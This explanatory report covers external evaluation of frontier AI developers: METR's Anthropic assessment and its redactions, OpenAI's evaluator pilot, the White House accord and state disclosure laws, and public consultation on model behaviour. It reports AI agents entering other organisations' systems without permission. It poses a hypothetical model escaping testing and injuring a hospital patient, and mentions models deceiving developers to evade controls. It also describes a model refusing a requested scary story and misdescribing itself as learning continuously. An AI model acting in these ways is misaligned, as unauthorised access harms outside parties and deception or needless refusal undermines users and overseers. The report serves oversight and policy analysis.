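The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to treat the difficulty of the tests, so the real uncertainty is larger. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look bigger than it was. The lower figure of 1.4 might mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

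If the central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress on these tests in one year as it used to make in two. A developer moving twice as fast as its rival would extend a three-month lead to six months after three months, measured at the rival's pace. A doubling is far less than the tenfold speed-up of an intelligence explosion, but METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

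METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company as a whole could still be moving only twice as fast. For example, if a project takes one week of coding and one week of waiting for a training run, making the coding 12 times faster makes the project only about 1.8 times as fast, because the training run still takes a week. Employees may also have overestimated the help they got, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

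METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers at Anthropic told METR that they saw "signs of life". These figures all concern tasks with clear goals and answers, so the acceleration on messier work could be smaller.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In the public version of the August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading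 indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public statement of "less than two" was accurate, but it suggested a margin that hardly existed, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of its research as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not conduct the assessment, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

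METR's correction came twelve weeks after Anthropic's report. A company working at twice its old speed would make more than five months' progress, measured at the old speed, in that time. Brinsa argues that such delays are serious when models help build their successors, because outsiders' only chance to intervene may be before disclosure.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, and wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

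The redaction rights for this assessment were broader than those announced in October.

| | November 5 assessment | October 15 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | August 12 | By October 15 |
| Access | Internal data and interviews, though Anthropic could refuse requests | Internal tools and systems, almost equal to the risk teams' |
| What Anthropic could redact | Any non-public information | Certain kinds of sensitive information |
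| Could METR tell readers about redactions? | Yes | Yes |

Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so in November Anthropic had something close to a veto over METR's evidence, though not over its conclusions. The assessment began two months before the October terms, which probably explains the difference. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) described the exceptions under the new terms as limited. The first report written wholly under those terms will be a better test.

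It may not be much more open, however. Anthropic said the November redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". When it announced the October terms, it also called details of training commercially sensitive. If those details fall into one of the permitted categories, Anthropic could make many of the same redactions again.

Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. If METR had published how Anthropic was speeding up its research, other developers could have copied the methods, and informing the public would also have sped up the race between developers. In a post reported by the Associated Press, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on these grounds. However, the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial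 position, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

Some subjects need less secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could say in the report that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it pointed out. Research methods are harder to discuss in public because they are closer to the core of the business.

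In September, speaking for herself, Cotra (2026) had explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why evaluators should publish evidence as well as verdicts. Competitors mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because sharing it privately is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry need evidence to help set standards, and they have less to gain from speed than company employees do. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, so a company cannot simply choose a friendly one. Cotra thought a careful reader of METR's August report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face could interpret it about as well as she could, but this was not true of the November assessment.

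A middle course would be to show the full evidence to a few more people. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read what METR had read, and if they kept it secret, Anthropic's rivals would not see it. Unlike METR, legislators would also have the power to act on it.

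### Gyges's objections

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published four days after Amodei's essay and a month before the October terms, answers "No". It argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Gyges points out that accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw, and thinks METR would probably fail such a test. The November assessment also had a more ordinary conflict of interest, because one team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review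 that person's work.

METR's published conclusions are some evidence against the charge. In May, METR reported that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion about catastrophic risk, and in November it reported that Anthropic might already have crossed a warning threshold. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to report either. Still, friendship can affect which questions people ask and how hard they press for an answer. Anthropic's redactions make METR's social ties matter more, because they withhold evidence that readers could check for signs of this influence.

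Gyges is right that six people cannot watch a company with thousands of employees, but they can choose a few important questions, as METR did in the autumn. METR's staff have previously argued that companies' reluctance to share information held evaluators back more than a shortage of people did. Anthropic has now removed part of that obstacle, so the shortage of people may start to matter more.

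The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic invited METR and can stop inviting it. During the November assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. There may have been an innocent reason, but a bank could not cancel a regulator's examination in this way. METR itself noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that risk could make an evaluator more cautious even without a threat.

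In 2024 METR said that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that it had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. Its priority was to develop methods that governments or other auditors could use. Cotra likewise doubts that "verification" is the right word for most of what evaluators can do today, because companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence. Gyges's criticism therefore applies more to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors than to anything METR has promised.

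Anthropic could make the arrangement harder to revoke without waiting for a law. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, could appoint the evaluators, so that executives could not dismiss them after a bad report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust already had the power to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so. A legal duty would be stronger and would also bind Anthropic's competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) moved in this direction by proposing principles for legislation alongside a list of Anthropic's voluntary measures.

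### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI took longer to act on Altman's pledge. On September 22 it said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms for access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

Almost eight weeks later, OpenAI began a pilot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. It also set out procedures for resolving disputes, talking with employees and publishing results. Clear rules for conversations with employees are useful because people who are unsure what they may say tend to say less. Internal data can show that a test score rose, but often only an employee can explain why or mention an experiment nobody wrote up. The procedures also include disclosure of conflicts of interest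 and cooling-off periods, which are sensible because evaluators and developers recruit the same people.

The pilot falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that it appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he pledged. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reached the same conclusion, though it praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and presented the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the accord AI companies had signed at the White House. Mowshowitz hoped the pilot would lead to full access rather than replace it.

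## The White House accord and the state disclosure laws

METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw. A company would find it more awkward to break the voluntary safety accord that six companies, rivals among them, signed publicly with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The largest developers also risk a fine if they break the laws California, New York and Illinois have passed, which make them disclose how they manage serious risks.

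### What the six companies signed

The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Despite its name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is about today's most capable models. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and told federal agencies the same day to use it instead.

Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits, whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

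1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
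4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and oversees the response.

The findings therefore go to the company's own directors. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives them. The value of the fourth layer depends on who chose the directors. A trust with no stake in Anthropic elects most of the company's board, but Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can choose the people who would judge Meta's safety.

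Zuckerberg also reportedly drafted the accord itself. He began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It names no penalty for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" without specifying them. Trump talked of a ten-person board to police AI safety, and soon afterwards announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force.

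The accord had no dates until the task force met the companies on December 3. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for their controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could therefore hire an auditor on December 31 and hear nothing from it for a year without missing a deadline.

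### Speed and flexibility

The best argument for the accord is that it already exists. It went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, whereas New York's law will take effect some eighteen months after the legislature first passed it. The accord also includes an important measure that the California and New York laws lack, an outside audit. Illinois requires one, but only from 2028. If the companies keep their word, auditors will be at work under the accord at least a year earlier.

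A voluntary standard is also easier to revise than a law. Legislators have to define a dangerous model in advance, and a definition based on computing power may stop making sense once better algorithms need less of it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards as they learn. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president made a similar case for working with companies instead of regulating them.

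The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. The accord could make such a law more likely or less likely. Companies that already pay for auditors would have less reason to fight a law requiring them, and legislators could copy whatever had worked. But the companies could also cite the accord as proof that no law is necessary. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) read Sacks's statement as a declaration that the job was done.

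### Letting companies police themselves

Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". The companies' recent record does little to support this. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and the website of Australia's public health insurance system, and Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI had also failed to notice when its agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found those intrusions, according to Görgen.

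OpenAI employees had warned managers months before the Hugging Face intrusion that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. Managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to a New York Times report that Görgen summarises. An internal team like the one the accord describes might have given the same warning and received the same answer. The board committee is supposed to prevent this, but its members also have a duty to a business that wants to release products.

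NPR reported that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. OpenAI counts its restricted pilot with outside evaluators towards the accord, so a company can apparently comply by doing less than it had already promised. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

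The word "independent" is also undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, imagines an evaluator that accepts a narrow assignment and writes a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator might also have helped design the controls it is assessing. Desai wants evaluators to disclose their business ties, use defined criteria and have someone else review their work. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would profit from such rules, but financial auditors have long had to follow similar ones, for good reason.

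### The three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, became law exactly a year before the accord and took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

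A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Kokotajlo expects the first AGI to be among such internal models.

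The developer writes its own framework but must then follow it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so a promise in the framework is legally enforceable, unlike the same promise in the White House accord. If Anthropic's framework said that an outside auditor would check its controls every year, California could fine it for not hiring one. The developer can weaken its framework but must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

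A fine of $1 million is tiny for such companies. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's revenue figure. Fines for several violations would add up, and a public finding that a company had lied about safety could drive customers away, but the fine itself would hardly deter a company that expected to gain a month's lead by breaking the rules.

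SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company about a substantial danger to the public. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. The protection does not cover an employee who takes the same warning to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

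New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same $500 million threshold and also requires published safety frameworks. It gives companies less time to report an incident, and its fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must register with the state, and The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that registration had opened by November. The act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public safety.

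Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two laws and also takes effect in January 2027. Its main addition is that large frontier developers must undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. Illinois is the first state to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | Applies to | Who must hear of a serious incident | Outside audit | Starts |
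|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six signatories | A committee of the company's board | Yes, with no date for finishing | First deadlines on December 31, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The state's emergency services office, within 15 days | No | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | The state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | No | January 1, 2027 |
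| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | State officials | Yes, every year | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### If a model injured someone

Suppose that in early 2027 an unreleased model gets out of its test environment, enters a hospital's network and shuts down some equipment, injuring a patient. The developer discovers this on March 1 and stops the model.

Under the accord, the internal team would tell the board committee, and the auditor might examine what went wrong. The public would learn about it only if the company, the hospital or an employee chose to speak.

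Under the state laws, the company would have to tell New York within 72 hours of determining what had happened, so by March 4 if it knew at once, and California by March 16. If the model were still loose and people were in imminent danger, California would require the company to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The hospital could also report the incident to California, which has to accept reports from the public. In Illinois, an auditor could ask in 2028 whether the company had followed its own safety rules.

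The public would learn about the incident much later than officials. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its emergency services office publishes only a yearly summary that combines incidents and leaves out names. The summary that included this incident would probably appear around January 2028, ten months after the injury, and would not identify the company. New York's new oversight office will also report once a year.

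Officials could act sooner, and those in California can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Some delay is also reasonable, since a detailed account might help someone repeat the attack. But the company's name would seldom help an attacker, and customers could use it to decide whom to trust.

Suppose the model had entered the hospital's network without hurting anybody. In California, losing control of a model, or having one stolen, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A model that entered the wrong network by accident would probably not qualify, so the company might have nothing to report.

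OpenAI's intrusion in Australia was close to this second case. The company learned of it in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox, according to Görgen, so it took at least ten days. New York's deadline would have been much shorter, but might not have applied because nobody was hurt. A legal deadline also doesn't help when the company hasn't noticed an intrusion, which is a good reason for outsiders like Transluce to look too.

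### Subpoenas and the federal bills

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand information without a new statute. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

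The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. This could give the accord some legal weight, because a company that advertises an independent audit but does not carry it out may be deceiving its customers. A subpoena is also harder to refuse than a request from METR. But the FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the public may learn little until a case ends. For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order.

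Neither California's law nor New York's gives officials the power to block a dangerous model. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that three proposals in Congress would do so, and that each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and provide for evaluations of models. None of the proposals was law by December 4.

| Proposal | Who could inspect | Who could block a model |
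|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The new regulator, through evaluations | The federal government |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, through evaluations | The federal government, whose approval every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The federal government |

Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would resemble METR's staff at Anthropic, except that the company could not make them leave. The MONITOR Act would require officials to approve a model before its release, whereas under a power to block, a company can release a model unless officials object in time. Requiring approval is safer if officials are slow or short of staff, but more frustrating for a company with a harmless product.

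All three would give the decision to the department behind the June order against Anthropic, so any of them would need published reasons and a right of appeal to guard against favouritism.

### Cost, incumbents and conflicting rules

Critics of state regulation worry that it will burden small companies and protect large ones. Amodei responds by pointing to the $500 million threshold, which exempts companies unlikely to build frontier models from most of the duties. But Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, replies that startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them. A startup may still have to meet the same standards if large customers come to expect them. Frazier also warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards could favour established companies and so worsen the concentration of power that Amodei fears.

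The objection is strongest just above the threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of its revenue on it, while Anthropic would spend about 0.03%. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents should cost far less than that, and any company training such large models already spends heavily on computing power. Audits will cost more, so Illinois will be a better test of the objection than California.

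Because the threshold is based on revenue, a laboratory with billions from investors but nothing to sell could train one of the most dangerous models in the world and still count as small. California would require it to report incidents but not to publish a safety framework, and the fines would not apply to it because they cover only large developers. A threshold based on spending would cover such a laboratory.

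Self-regulation can favour incumbents too. The six signatories, which include no smaller competitors, will meet to write standards. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have separately been planning their own standards body since July, which would, among other tasks, decide how companies report incidents. If a legislature wrote the rules instead, a startup's founders could at least testify against the bill or vote against its sponsor.

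So far, the states' rules differ mostly in degree. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will meet both New York's deadline and California's ordinary one, and it can publish one framework that satisfies the strictest state. California also lets its emergency services office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. The differences would become a serious problem if one state required a company to disclose something that another required it to keep secret, or if fifty states each sent their own auditor.

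OpenAI proposed a way around this in June, as Khan (2026) explains. Under what the company called "reverse federalism", Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a single national framework. That would spare companies the duplication and protect people in the many states that have passed no such laws. The strength of the protections would depend on which state's version Congress copied. If it chose California's 15-day rule and barred states from setting stricter ones, New Yorkers would lose their 72-hour rule.

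## Asking the public how AI models should behave

A few AI developers have asked members of the public directly for their views, mostly on how a chatbot should behave. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI called for public consultation on major decisions, but the only experiments it planned were about chatbot behavior. They began three months later.

### OpenAI's ten grants

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 from the company's nonprofit for testing democratic ways to choose the rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Applicants could choose from a list of policy questions, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI limited the grants to how models behave. OpenAI acknowledged that other matters, such as the economic effects of AI, might benefit from democratic oversight.

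OpenAI funded the teams more to develop methods of consulting the public than to get answers from it. Each team recruited its own participants and combined their views in its own way, so there was no single sample or overall result. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs* collects the teams' code and reports. One of the projects, "Case Law for AI Policy", gathered judgements on particular cases, much as courts build up precedents. Another, "Generative Social Choice", used language models to write a short list of statements that would together represent a divided population.

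Another team, Collective Dialogues, found that 85% of its participants supported a clause saying that a policy should be updated regularly as new issues arose and AI improved, according to Rappler. The clause is easy to agree with, and it doesn't tell a developer what its model should do today. The team also found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI, which is some evidence against the view that such questions are too technical for the public.

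The grants' main result inside OpenAI was a new team, Collective Alignment, whose job was to design a way to collect public input and train models on it. The grants did not oblige OpenAI to adopt any rule.

### A constitution by vote

Anthropic already had a method that could use such input. It trained its Claude models on a "constitution", which in 2023 was a list of principles the company had chosen. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to give the public more influence over technology, asked Americans to write a different list. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the resulting model in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), and believe it was the first language model trained on principles from the public.

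A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The invitation was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, a website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if fewer were available, before writing their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

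The organisers did not simply choose the most popular statements, because a large group could then have outvoted a small one every time. Polis placed participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, with people who had voted alike close together, and divided the map into clusters. There were two. For each statement, the organisers estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares. They called the result "group-aware consensus":

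score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The table applies this formula to three invented statements. Group A has 800 members and group B has 200.

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should admit its mistakes | 88% | 86% | 88% | 0.76 |
| The AI should avoid jokes about religion | 98% | 55% | 89% | 0.54 |
| The AI should always take the user's side | 75% | 25% | 65% | 0.19 |

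The rule about jokes would come first in an ordinary vote, but here it scores well below the rule about mistakes because nearly half of the smaller group does not support it. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement, so a statement can also score low because a group is unsure about it.

The organisers then took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They matched the number mainly to make the training more likely to work. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. A statement could reach this with about 85% support in each group, but it failed if either group's support was below 72.3%, even if the other group was unanimous.

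Researchers merged similar statements by hand and rewrote them as 75 principles, each an instruction for choosing between two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a model wrote pairs of answers, a judge model picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle, and the first model became more likely to give answers like those picked.

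The method is good at finding common ground, but some of it is bland. One principle favours the response with "the most good qualities", which is hard to disagree with and gives a model almost no guidance. The organisers also asked whether the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and whether it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither priority had enough support in both groups, so the constitution doesn't address the question. When such values conflict and the public's list doesn't cover it, the developer or the model will have to decide what the model does.

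### What the public's model did differently

In 2023, Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both were far weaker than the models of 2026.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (Elo points) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
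| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher |

Raters also compared how harmful the models were, and the scores differed by 22 Elo points. Huang and colleagues label this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better. The difference is small, since a model with a 22-point lead would win about 53% of comparisons.

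The lower bias is the most encouraging result. The public's list included a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list lacked, and disability bias fell especially far. But the researchers did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles, so it is only plausible that this principle caused the drop.

The last row shows that a model trained on Americans' wishes ended up sounding less like Americans, probably because participants had asked for neutrality and the model more often declined to give political opinions. People may not want a chatbot that shares their politics, especially if other people will use it too.

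Some of the differences were improvements. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model replied that it had no view. Other differences were odd. The public's list favoured both creativity and the "least scary" response, but nobody had told the model which principle should take priority, and it refused to tell a scary story that a user had asked for. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied "Absolutely!" and misleadingly described itself as continuously learning. A principle about learning from mistakes had probably encouraged this answer. A participant who voted for that principle may well have wanted a model that really did learn, but training on a constitution could only change how the model talked.

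Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude, but in March 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it introduced a new constitution, which *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes as a "holistic document" explaining the company's vision for Claude. In *Claude’s Constitution*, the company credits many people inside and outside Anthropic, along with several Claude models, but the document is the final authority on Anthropic's own vision.

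### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, sets out how its models should behave. By February 2025, pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to it, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a new exercise.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. OpenAI showed each person 5 to 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects, with four possible replies to each. Participants ranked the replies, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI did not ask them to comment on the Model Spec itself.

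A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Random rankings would score 50% if OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of replies, so the result may be less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI notes that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training instead of the Model Spec.

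Where the rankings differed, OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model each drafted changes to bring the Model Spec closer to the participants' views, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OpenAI clarified its wording on political content so that models could write it for a broad or unspecified audience. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company did not accept two larger changes that many participants wanted. It rejected allowing more political content tailored to particular people because it feared political targeting on a large scale, and it put off allowing erotica for consenting adults for more research and product work.

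### The exercises of 2026

In January OpenAI researchers published about 15,000 criteria that these participants had written for 986 requests (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). Participants rated the criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the response should assess polygyny's effects on gender equality, while another was that it should leave out moral commentary unless the user wanted it.

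The researchers kept all of these in one version of the data and made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria for each request, chosen mainly for their high average ratings. The shorter version treats minorities very differently from Anthropic's method. If 80% of people rate a criterion at +8 and 20% rate it at −6, the average is 5.2, which doesn't show the minority's objection. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views. Participants also never saw the criteria that others had added, so a high average could come from only the person who wrote the criterion.

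To test the criteria, 982 people, including 297 newcomers, ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the answer that scored better on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, while the crowd's combined ranking matched the scores on about 75% of pairs. The scores therefore give a fair idea of what a group prefers but are a poor guide to what any one person wants. Hitzig and colleagues offered the data for research and for diagnosing models, not as a set of rules for ChatGPT.

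Anthropic consulted more people in 2026 but asked them for less specific guidance. In March it published interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users about how they used AI and what hopes and fears they had about it, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. The participants were volunteers, and they did not vote on rules.

Anthropic also invited scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups to discuss what it means for an AI to be good. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes how one discussion, about mentors who act as an external conscience, led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests, though pausing to use the tool may have helped as much as the reminder. The advice was useful, but it came from a few well-chosen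 people who did not claim to represent everyone else. Anthropic said only that the conversations "might inform" Claude's constitution and training.

### Who was asked

A random sample of 1,000 people can measure opinion in a country of any size to within about three percentage points, so sample size is a weaker objection to OpenAI's study than it seems. OpenAI lists it as a limitation because 1,000 people are very few compared with the world's population.

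Both companies' results are limited by how few people judged each item. In Anthropic's experiment, each of the 275 statements received at most about 139 votes on average. If those votes came equally from the two groups, a score of 0.72 would have a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. The median score was 0.70, so chance probably decided whether many statements near the cut-off became principles. In OpenAI's study, about 17 people considered each request, fewer than the number of countries taking part.

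The samples were also not random. Anthropic's participants had to have both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, which excluded many people who had only heard of ChatGPT. The survey company could not balance the sample by race. Huang and colleagues say that earlier trials without the screening questions were more likely to produce spammy answers, and they recommend first teaching people about AI in communities that know little about it. That would be slower and more expensive but much fairer, since people who never discuss AI may still lose a job or be refused a loan because of it.

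The greatest gap in Anthropic's sample was that it included no one outside the United States. Anthropic's own constitution had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries. The organisers included respect for non-Western perspectives among their starting statements, but nothing like it appears in the public's list. The participants may have had no hostile intent, and many may have passed on the statement rather than voting against it. Still, a consultation in one country removed a protection for people in others, who had no vote. Huang and colleagues say that their participants cannot speak for everyone AI affects.

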